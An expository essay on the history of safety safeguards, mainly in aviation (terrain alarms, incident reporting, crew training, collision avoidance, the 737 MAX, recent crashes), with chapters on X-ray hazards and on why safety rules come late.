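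In May 1978 an airliner near Pensacola, Florida, kept descending toward the water for nine seconds while its ground proximity alarm sounded. The flight engineer then switched the alarm off, wrongly believing that someone had told him to, and the aircraft crashed. In April 1980 a British charter crew had five seconds' warning of a ridge on Tenerife. The pilot added power and reversed his turn but did not climb, although an immediate steep climb would have cleared the ridge. The National Transportation Safety Board wanted the FAA to make airlines train pilots to climb at full power without first judging whether the alarm was genuine, unless they could see at once that they were clear of the ground. By then better designs had almost eliminated unwanted warnings.

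Even the early alarms saved some aircraft. For the NASA study *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, Porter and Loomis (1981) searched about 23,000 incident reports from 1976 to 1980. In 18 serious incidents, the cockpit alarm or a similar alarm on a controller's radar prompted the recovery. In 6 of these, the alarm was apparently the only warning, and the aircraft would probably have crashed without it.

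### Adding a map

Don Bateman, the engineer behind the original system, later added a stored map of the world's terrain. A computer compares the map with the aircraft's position, height and direction, so it can warn of a ridge that is still miles ahead. Getting the map was harder than coming up with the idea. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*, his team at one point used First World War maps of Germany. The breakthrough came after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the Russian government sold the team a formerly secret set of military maps.

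The new system went on sale in the mid-1990s. American Airlines at first declined to buy it, then changed its mind after one of its aircraft flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The FAA required terrain maps in March 2000. The deadline for airlines to install them was March 2005 (SKYbrary, *SE001*, 2022), 31 years after the first ground proximity rule.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working terrain system of this kind had yet had such a crash. Worldwide, the rate of these crashes fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017, though 42 fatal ones still occurred in the last ten of those years. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that better cockpit navigation displays also contributed.

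Most alarms are still false. Britain's regulator found that crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights, according to FlightGlobal, and that false alerts outnumbered genuine ones by seven to one. That implies about 23 false alerts per million flights, or one in every 44,000 flights. Pilots now hear so few false alarms that they have little chance to get into the habit of ignoring them. An unnecessary climb also does very little harm compared with a crash.

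### Why pilots report to NASA

Witnesses at the hearing on Flight 514 said that pilots and controllers kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment. Their fear had some basis, since in December 1971 the FAA had ended a four-year-old policy of granting immunity to pilots who reported near collisions, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that quotes the agency's chronology.

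In spring 1975 the FAA started a reporting program. Pilots doubted that an agency with the power to suspend their licenses would protect them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, analyzes the reports and sends the results to the FAA and the industry, except that it passes reports of criminal offenses to the FAA and the Justice Department, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

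The FAA pays for the system and offers pilots an incentive to use it. A person who reports an incident within ten days receives limited immunity from the agency's penalties. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not disclose it. AOPA credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with fighting inside the agency for strong immunity. (Some people now want a similar system for AI.)

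People seem to have trusted the arrangement. In an early batch of reports, more than 99% included the reporter's name. From these, NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. It received 108 replies, and in 70 of them the respondent said that somebody was acting on the problem. Every airline could now learn about a misleading chart or clearance after one crew had survived it.

The number of reports cannot show whether flying is becoming safer, because reporting is voluntary. If crews have 100 near misses in a year and report 20% of them, NASA receives 20 reports. If near misses then fall to 50 but crews report 60% of them, NASA receives 30. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, presumably much more because of growing trust in the system and increased traffic than because of greater danger. Porter and Loomis found an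 unexplained peak in reports involving terrain in early 1978.

Reports also give an uneven picture of who makes mistakes. Porter and Loomis counted 83 terrain incidents that reporters blamed on controllers and 43 that they blamed on pilots. But pilots filed two thirds of all the terrain reports, and a pilot who drops too low and recovers unnoticed may decide to say nothing. Still, people do report their own mistakes, or at least those of their own profession. Pilots filed 28 of the 43 reports about pilots' errors, and controllers filed 31 of the 83 about controllers' errors.

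### Training crews to speak up

Sometimes a crew member notices a danger but cannot get the captain to act on it. On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had begun his takeoff without clearance and continued after his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. In December 1978, a United DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press him hard enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

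After Portland, the NTSB recommended training in what became known as crew resource management. Alan Diehl, an investigator and psychologist, wrote the recommendation, according to *Crew resource management*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The training teaches captains to invite doubts and junior crew to state them plainly. It also teaches crews to divide work so that one person keeps flying the aircraft while another deals with a fault. Later versions assumed that crews would always make some errors. They taught crews to avoid errors, catch the ones they made and limit the consequences of the rest, according to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999).

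Researchers evaluate crew resource management training by four measures: whether trainees liked it, whether they learned from it, whether they behaved differently and whether the organization had fewer accidents. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations in *Team training in the skies* and found that the training generally did well on the first three measures, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed another 28 and described the training's true impact as still undetermined.

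*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) provides a more direct test, using US Navy aviation from 1997 to 2007. Aviators found crew resource management training useful and generally knew the material, but there was no good evidence that it had changed the accident rate.

This is weaker evidence against the training than it may seem. If an airline makes 500,000 flights a year, each with a 1-in-5-million chance of a fatal crash (both figures are invented), it would expect one fatal crash every ten years. If training halved the risk, it would expect one every 20 years, and nobody could tell the difference within a working lifetime. The training is also compulsory, so there are no untrained airline crews to compare with. It probably helps, since crews who speak up earlier should catch more errors, but the evidence for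 it is much weaker than the evidence for the terrain alarm.

### Collision avoidance

Airlines began looking for a device to prevent collisions after the Grand Canyon disaster of 1956. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explains why the search took so long. The three systems the FAA tested between 1971 and 1975 performed poorly in crowded airspace. Each could also detect only aircraft that carried the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost no protection.

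A collision avoidance design first demonstrated in 1974 used transponders, the radio units that most aircraft already carried to answer air traffic control radar, so it protected its owner from all those aircraft as soon as it was installed. But the signals interfered with one another in heavy traffic, and fixing this required costly ground equipment. In 1981 the FAA chose an improved version that needed no ground equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

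Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal that triggers the transponders of nearby aircraft. The time a reply takes to arrive gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude. The computer then estimates

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying toward each other at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so at 8 miles apart they have 30 seconds. TCAS first announces "traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it announces a climb or descent 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It never announces a turn, because its measurements of direction are too rough to show which way would be safe. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange signals so that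 one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot advise a climb or descent unless the other aircraft's transponder reports altitude. Reducing the risk of midair collisions therefore also meant changing the equipment on small private aircraft, whose owners gained less from the change than airline passengers did.

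On August 31, 1986, a small private aircraft and an Aeroméxico airliner collided over Cerritos, a Los Angeles suburb. The crash killed 67 people in the two aircraft and 15 on the ground, according to FOX 5 DC's *A look back at a 1986 fatal plane crash*. The FAA proposed a rule on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in August 1987, and that December Congress required the system on airliners with more than 30 seats. The same law required more aircraft to carry altitude-reporting transponders.

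Congress allowed 18 months for certification and another 30 for installation, which set the deadline at the end of 1991 (Kuchar and Drumm give 1992). A later law moved the deadline to the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision. Most of those 37 years were invention delay. The first commercial units entered service in 1990, more than two years after Congress passed the requirement.

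Worldwide, the rate of midair collisions involving jet airliners fell by about 90% between 1970 and 2004, while flying hours more than quadrupled. The collision avoidance system TCAS was in service for only the last 14 of those years, so it cannot explain the whole fall. Air traffic control had also improved, and no two airliners under positive control had collided in the United States since 1965. Kuchar and Drumm, whose laboratory helped develop TCAS, credit it with preventing several catastrophic accidents.

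### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Most of these safeguards followed a particular crash. In 1997 the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose safeguards more systematically. It aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents on American airlines by 80% within ten years, a goal the industry considered ambitious.

The team studied past accidents, ranked their causes and listed measures that might have prevented them. It compared each measure's expected reduction in risk with its cost, according to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Members decided by consensus what to do and carried it out voluntarily. Ranking the causes directed money toward the largest risks, which are not always the ones most recently in the news.

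The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* omits these other factors and presents the reduction as the result of the team's measures.

The FAA's wording is easier to defend, because airlines would have adopted some of the measures anyway. Terrain maps were the first item on the team's list, but the system had been on sale since the mid-1990s, and the FAA had proposed to require it in August 1998. SKYbrary's *SE001 DIP*, a copy of the team's plan, assumed that rule would arrive in early 2000. The FAA belonged to the team, so the team may have sped up the rule or helped airlines comply, but it cannot take credit for all the lives the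 maps saved.

The 83% figure is also based on very few accidents. NATA (2017) quotes an award citation that praised the team for two consecutive years without deaths on scheduled airlines. If airlines averaged one fatal accident a year, about 14% of two-year periods would have none by chance. The starting point also matters. Two US crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and any comparison that starts from such a deadly period will probably show an improvement even if nothing has changed.

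It is unclear which measure fell by 83%. The target concerned the rate of fatal accidents, the FAA reports the risk of death, and the award citation refers to the risk of a fatal accident. The risk of death can change by a different amount than the fatal accident measures because some crashes kill only some of the people aboard.

Because crashes are rare, analysts also study data from ordinary flights. Modern airliners record hundreds of measurements on every flight, which show events such as terrain alarms and approaches that were too fast or too steep. Unlike voluntary reports, these recordings cover uneventful flights too, so analysts can calculate the true rate of such events and see within months whether a new procedure has reduced it. The FAA's program to pool this data from many airlines began only in 2007, too late to explain much of the improvement in safety by 2008.

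## How much safer flying became, and the accidents that interrupted the trend

A single country has too few airline crashes to show a reliable ten-year trend, so it helps to look at the whole world over half a century. Arnold Barnett has traced the risk of death per passenger boarding back to 1968. MIT News' *Study* reports his latest update, written with Jan Reig Torra. The last column converts his figures to deaths per billion boardings.

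| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 73 |

The risk fell 39-fold between the first period and the last, whose midpoints are 47.5 years apart. That gives

yearly fall = 1 − (1 ÷ 39)^(1 ÷ 47.5) ≈ 7.4%

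At that pace the risk halves about every nine years, though the decline was uneven. The risk fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the second and third periods, but by almost 3 between the fourth and fifth.

Barnett counts deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. He groups the years because the number of deaths varies so much from one year to the next. According to an earlier MIT News article, 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018. A passenger who changes planes boards twice and runs the risk twice. Barnett's study of 2008–17 did not try to explain the trend, but he has since suggested a mixture of better technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

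### Rich countries, poor countries and the pandemic

Barnett sorts countries into three groups by their safety records. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. The second is mostly industrializing countries such as India, Brazil and Turkey, though it also includes South Korea and Singapore. The third is all other countries.

| Boardings per passenger death | 2008–17 | 2018–22 |
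|---|---|---|
| First group | 33.1 million | About 80 million |
| Second group | 7.4 million | About 80 million |
| Third group | 1.2 million | About 2.2 million |

Together, these figures imply about 14 billion boardings and 1,000 passenger deaths worldwide in 2018–22. The third group had about a seventh of the boardings and more than four fifths of the deaths.

Much of the second group's apparent elevenfold improvement was probably luck. Only 153 passengers died in the first two groups combined, 123 of them in one crash in China. Since then, a crash in South Korea has killed 179 people and one in India 260, so the second group's next figure will look much worse.

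The latest period also includes the pandemic, and Barnett kept deaths from Covid-19 out of the main series. He and Reig Torra estimated separately that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Adding these would put the risk for 2018–22 at roughly 1 in 2.4 million boardings, slightly worse than in 1998–2007. But most of the victims were not passengers and caught the virus from people who had flown, so the combined figure would not measure a passenger's chance of dying. Barnett's choice seems right for judging aircraft and crews, though it leaves out a real harm of air travel.

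### The figures for 2023 to 2025

The two main international counts differ on whether fatal accidents rose or fell in 2025. ICAO counts accidents on scheduled flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts accidents on charter and cargo flights, but leaves out those with less serious damage unless somebody dies.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO: all accidents | 95 | 85 |
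| ICAO: fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| ICAO: deaths | 296 | 387 |
| IATA: all accidents | 54 | 51 |
| IATA: fatal accidents | 7 | 8 |
| IATA: deaths on board | 244 | 394 |

Deaths rose in 2025 by both counts, mainly because of the crash in India. ICAO's figures show the rate rising from 65 deaths per billion passengers in 2024 to 78 in 2025.

Two bad years do not mean the long improvement has ended. ICAO (2025) counted only 72 deaths in 2023. If about 4.2 billion people flew that year, the average for 2023–25 was about 55 deaths per billion passengers. Extending Barnett's trend to 2024 gives about 54, though the match is partly a coincidence because ICAO's total includes crew and people on the ground.

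IATA's figures suggest slower progress. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25. At that pace, the rate would halve in about 13 years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. Both airlines come from Barnett's third group of countries, and these two crashes account for almost a third of the passenger deaths estimated above for 2018–22. But both aircraft had the same design fault, and they were designed by Boeing and approved by the FAA in the United States.

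The MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines sat farther forward, which made the nose rise too easily when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could raise it again with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could push it down again. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times.

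A crew could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Pilots already had a checklist for this, but it described a motor that ran continuously, and MCAS kept stopping and starting. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the night before, after an extra pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting the power. Their report to the mechanics did not mention that they had cut the power, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

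In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives published its finding that Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. This arrangement has a practical justification, because the manufacturer has far more engineers than the FAA and they know the design best. But it gave those employees a conflict of interest similar to that of the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who were also paid by the businesses they checked. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false MCAS command within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more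 than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Investigators suspected MCAS within days of the first crash. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian crash came about three months later. That crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they turned the power back on.

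Regulators then grounded the MAX, which stayed out of service for 20 months in the United States. The revised software compares both sensors and no longer keeps repeating its command. Pilots now train for the fault in a simulator.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. The route's maximum altitude there was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

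Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described the investigators' analysis to Congress. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency. He told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to land on the runway beside their route, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The crew said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and he agreed. It was dark and five airplanes were approaching from the south, so the crew may have been looking at the wrong one.

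About 20 seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The crew again said they had the jet in sight. The investigators thought the controller was slower to notice the danger because pilots had kept themselves apart by sight so many times before.

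Records of close approaches showed the danger years earlier. Daleo, a writer for *Flying* magazine, reported that airliners and helicopters had come near each other around the airport over 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. Most were probably routine at an airport with a helicopter route beside it. But in 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were extremely close.

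The NTSB placed most of the blame on the FAA. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the board's findings that the FAA had put the route too near the runway approach, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots seeing one another. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the Army's safety management too. The FAA restricted most helicopter flights near the airport two days after the collision and permanently closed that stretch of the route in mid-March. The closure required no new equipment, so the FAA could have made it years earlier.

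### Equipment that nobody had to install

Better cockpit equipment might also have prevented the collision. The jet's collision avoidance system announced "traffic", but it does not tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast, is optional. The NTSB says it has supported ADS-B In since 2008, 17 years before the collision.

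An NTSB simulation found that such a receiver would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The crew actually had 19 seconds of warning, according to *Safety First & Always*, a page by the pilots' union ALPA. But the receiver works best when the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, and the helicopter was not. The Army kept the helicopter's ADS-B Out off for security reasons, even though this was a training flight.

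Congress has tried to require the equipment but has not yet passed a law. The Senate unanimously approved a bill in 2025, but it fell one vote short in the House in February 2026 after the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing cost and security, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. In April the House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10. An earlier committee version gave certain aircraft until the end of 2031 to comply and let some use portable receivers (see AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*). The pilots' union wanted a full system built into airliners.

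On November 17, 2026, two leading senators announced an agreement to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported that the rules for military aircraft were still unsettled. The negotiators had not agreed on a text but hoped to pass a law by the end of the year. If the final law keeps the 2031 deadline, that deadline will fall 23 years after the NTSB first supported the equipment.

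### Air India 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's investigators published a preliminary report a month later, and Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) gives the main official findings. About three seconds after liftoff, the two switches that control the fuel supply moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and both engines lost power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The switches went back to "run" within about 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover in time.

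Investigators have not established why the switches moved. In July 2026 a minister told India's parliament that the manufacturer's examination had found no abnormality in them, though the larger unit that contains them was still being inspected (ETV Bharat, *Air-India Flight Crash*, 2026). That makes a faulty switch less likely, but it does not prove that a pilot moved the switches, let alone deliberately.

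In 2018, the FAA advised airlines to check whether the locks on such switches were engaged. Air India did not make the checks because they were not mandatory, according to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). Nobody has shown that skipping the checks contributed to the crash.

International rules call for a final report within a year where possible. On November 18, 2026, the Indian government said the investigation of the Ahmedabad crash was in its last stage, and Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* still described it as unfinished on November 30. Such delays are common. IATA found that states had completed reports as the rules require for only 63% of accidents in 2019–23, and for only 19% in Africa. Until a report appears, other airlines may not know what they need to fix.

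### Dangers that a low accident rate can hide

An airport can have a serious hazard for decades without an accident. If the helicopter route near Washington had carried a 2% chance of a collision each year (an invented figure), the chance of 20 years without one would have been 0.98^20, or about 67%. Nobody could have detected the danger from the airport's clean record or the falling worldwide accident rate. The 85 very close approaches were evidence of it, but somebody needed the job of looking for them and the authority to move the route.

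Near-miss records would have been less help with the 737 MAX. The aircraft was new, and the dangerous behavior appeared only when a sensor failed, so there was little experience to learn from before the first crash. Decades of safe flights in older 737s had not tested MCAS, which those aircraft lacked. To find the fault in advance, someone had to ask what would happen if one sensor failed and test whether ordinary pilots could cope. Boeing had part of the answer by 2012, but the FAA never received that result and so could not act on it.

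After the Lion Air crash, the FAA no longer had that excuse, but it still let the aircraft fly. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive for airlines and Boeing, and the FAA expected pilots to control the risk by following their checklist until the new software was ready.

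## Why the safeguards came late

Most of the earlier delays lasted much longer than the four months the 737 MAX kept flying, and had more than one cause. The table divides the delay for each of five safeguards into recognition, invention, rule and installation stages. "None" means a stage was already over when the one before it ended.

| Safeguard | Recognition | Invention | Rule | Installation |
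|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure test and locked valve on US passenger steamboats | 1816–36 (20 years) | None (proposed in 1817) | 1836–52 (16 years) | About 1 year |
| US insurers' rules against electrical fires | 1879–81 (2 years) | Almost none | 1881–97 (16 years from New York's rules to a national code) | Unfinished in the 1970s |
| GFCI in US bathrooms | 1879–1946 (67 years) | 1946–61 (15 years) | 1961–75 (14 years) | Still unfinished |
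| Fatigue test on a complete airliner cabin | 1952–54 (2 years) | None | 1954–56 (2 years) | None (applied to new designs) |
| Collision avoidance units in US airliners | Over by 1956 | 1956–90 (34 years) | None (law passed in 1987) | 1990–93 (3 years) |

The slowest step was recognition for the GFCI, invention for collision avoidance, and installation for house wiring, so no single cause can explain all five rows. The dates depend on judgment. Philadelphia's panel proposed the locked valve and the pressure test in 1817, and both could be used without the Franklin Institute's findings. The delay in making rules for steamboats was 35 years if counted from that proposal.

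### Hazards that people did not understand

Ignorance explains the longest wait in the table, the 67 years before Dalziel estimated how little current could kill. It explains much less of the delay in making New York's street wires safe, since newspapers reported the deaths as they happened.

The danger of X-rays was especially well hidden. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and doctors around the world quickly began using them. *New York Letter*, an early medical report, describes an old soldier whose doctor X-rayed his diseased knee with a long exposure. The man felt no discomfort at first, but about three weeks later the knee turned red and painful and the tissue began to die. A surgeon eventually amputated the leg.

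Lambert writes in *Radiation*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on neglected warnings, that many people could not feel X-rays and so assumed the rays were harmless. Others blamed X-ray injuries on static electricity or on unusually sensitive patients. In 1898, Stover complained in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* that newspaper stories about burns had frightened the public in Denver and were hampering surgeons. Elihu Thomson, the inventor who had worked on safety devices for high-voltage current, held his little finger in an X-ray beam over several days, injured it badly, and warned others against overexposure.

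X-ray burns appeared within weeks, but cancer took decades. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 workers who died of skin disease caused by X-rays. On average, chronic skin inflammation began about 8 years after they started using the rays. Cancer or the loss of a finger followed after about 20 years, and death after about 30.

Early researchers could not have seen this pattern. In 1911 a researcher named Hesse studied ten deaths and found an average of only nine and a half years between first use of X-rays and death. Nobody had then used X-rays for much more than 15 years, so his sample could not include the many users who would die later.

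To estimate the risk, Kemerink and colleagues needed to know how many people used X-rays, which nobody had recorded. They started from a memorial book with biographies of 404 people whose deaths it attributed to radiation, and checked how many of these people appeared on the membership lists of radiological societies. If the lists covered the same share of the book's victims as of all users, then

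all users = members on the list × (victims then working ÷ victims on the list)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the people in the book were working in a given year and 5 of them belonged to a society with 200 members. The estimate would be 200 × (20 ÷ 5), or 800 users.

An estimated 10% to 25% of those who began using X-rays in 1896 eventually died from radiation, compared with 1% to 2% of those who began between 1900 and 1908. The figure for 1896 is speculative because it depends on the assumption that the number of users grew steadily. Still, the risk seems to have fallen a long way before the German Radiological Society published the first set of protection rules in 1913. Operators probably became more careful because they could see the burns. Smaller doses caused no burns, so operators had no warning of the harm. An expert meeting did not conclude until 1949 that any dose might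 carry some risk.

### Missing components and high prices

Sometimes engineers knew what they wanted before they could build it. They first needed reliable transistors for the American GFCI, detailed maps for the improved terrain alarm, and a collision avoidance design that worked in crowded skies.

Price is a weaker explanation because it depends partly on the rules. If the code's writers had waited for GFCIs to become cheap, the price would probably have fallen more slowly.

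The boiler test that Congress required for steamboats in 1852 needed only cold water, a pump and a gauge, so neither missing components nor high prices explain why the rule took so long.

### Who paid and who got hurt

Safeguards tended to come sooner when the people who paid for them also bore the losses, as fire insurers and airlines did. Steamboat owners mostly did not bear the losses from their accidents.

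X-rays fit this explanation less well, because the operators themselves got hurt and many still ignored advice about shielding. German manufacturers, engineers and other suppliers of the equipment were almost three times as likely as doctors to become victims, according to Kemerink and colleagues, although they presumably knew the machines best. A personal stake in safety does little to protect people who do not believe in the danger or who cannot work without exposure.

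Operators got protection from radiation before patients did. Britain issued its first legal rules on radiation safety in 1961 and separate rules for medical uses in 1988. According to Lambert, the government's advisers found in 1990 that hospitals could cut the total dose to patients by nearly half. Patients bore the risk from the extra dose, but they did not choose the equipment or the length of the exposure.

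### Business opposition and public disasters

Companies sometimes delayed safety rules after a remedy was available. New York's lighting companies delayed them in court, and building contractors opposed the GFCI.

But others, such as Edison in 1889 and the established airlines in 1938, pushed for rules that would hurt their rivals. A company's position on a rule is therefore poor evidence of how many lives the rule would save.

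Governments often acted soon after many people had died at once. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in the year the Moselle exploded, and the FAA ordered ground proximity alarms within weeks of the 1974 crash near Dulles. Electric shocks in American homes killed about three times as many people each year as that crash did, but the victims died one at a time. The rule requiring ground fault circuit interrupters in bathrooms took 14 years.

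Disasters can speed the passage of bad laws as easily as good ones. The 1838 act achieved little. When Congress wrote the stronger act of 1852, it had the Franklin Institute's research and 14 years' experience with the earlier law.

### Old equipment

The slow replacement of old equipment explains most of the remaining delay in American houses. But governments decide how much old equipment to exempt from new rules. Congress made airlines install collision avoidance units in aircraft they already owned, while American electrical codes generally exempted existing houses.

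Houses were exempt partly because of the risk of false trips on old wiring, and partly because tens of millions of households would each have needed an electrician. An airline, by contrast, has its own mechanics and a government inspector who can ground its aircraft.

### The case for waiting

Some delay may do more good than harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks generally makes life safer in the long run, because people learn from the mistakes. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", which allows a new activity only if its supporters can show in advance that it will do no harm.

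Wildavsky called the attempt to predict and prevent dangers "anticipation". *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". His alternative was "resilience", the ability to recover and learn from mistakes. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because nobody can foresee most dangers and a society that prepares only for the ones it expects will cope badly with the others. But he agreed that society should try to prevent some large-scale harms.

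Wildavsky had already defended risk-taking in *Trial Without Error*, a letter of April 1979. He was answering readers who might think that the recent accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had refuted him. He wrote that dangers were unlikely to have grown so quickly in so many areas of life at once, so the rise in public fear probably owed more to changes in people's attitudes than to changes in the risks.

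Wildavsky argued against early rules partly because banning a familiar chemical with a slight risk may lead people to use a less well understood substitute, according to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers. A law that requires today's safest practice can also stop people from trying a better one. *Risks in the Modern World*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, adds his argument that an expensive rule may cause deaths by making people poorer. Richer people can buy better food, housing and medical care. Wildavsky therefore wanted every safety rule to prevent more deaths than it caused.

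The 1978 estimate put the cost of the GFCI rules for outdoor and bathroom sockets at nearly $4 million per life saved. At that cost, the rules would have failed that test only if making Americans roughly $4 million poorer caused more than one death, which is hard to measure.

The history of these technologies lends support to Wildavsky's view. Some early safeguards and proposals worked badly or would have cost too much, such as the Evans safety guard on steamboats, Edison's voltage limits and the 5 mA household switches that South African manufacturers withdrew. In each case people learned from use what would have been hard to work out beforehand.

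Regulators may also have a personal reason to be too cautious. The public blames an official who approves a drug that kills patients, but it rarely notices the patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval. Public attention can also make officials too lax, because they may neglect a rare danger, such as a new pandemic, until it arrives.

Safety and progress sometimes go together. Electric light was brighter than gas and less likely to start a fire. Better drug testing is an advance in medicine even though it slows the approval of new drugs. People can also choose to develop the protection before the dangerous part, as the Wright brothers did when they learned to control a glider before adding an engine.

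### When only the requirement was missing

Waiting is useful only if someone learns from it and acts on the lesson. Several safeguards were already understood and feasible, but nobody required them, and people kept dying.

William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use as little X-ray exposure as possible. He recommended shielding the tube and devised a test in which the operator placed a photographic plate outside the shielded tube. If the plate did not fog within seven minutes, the shielding was good enough. According to Lambert, many of his warnings went unheeded.

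More than a decade later, another dentist bought an X-ray machine and asked what protection he needed. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) recalls that he "was assured over and over again" that he could do without a lead screen. The machine came with a lead glass bowl around the tube, which was supposed to be enough. About a year later, the skin on the fingers of his right hand broke out, and at first neither he nor the doctor he consulted knew why.

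Rollins had also warned against X-raying pregnant women. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart and her colleagues linked the practice to childhood leukemia, but the medical authorities at first rejected their findings. Lambert cites a later estimate that these examinations had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or about 75 cases a year in Britain. Rollins could not have known about the leukemia, but if doctors had followed his advice to avoid unnecessary exposure, fewer of them would have needed to know about it.

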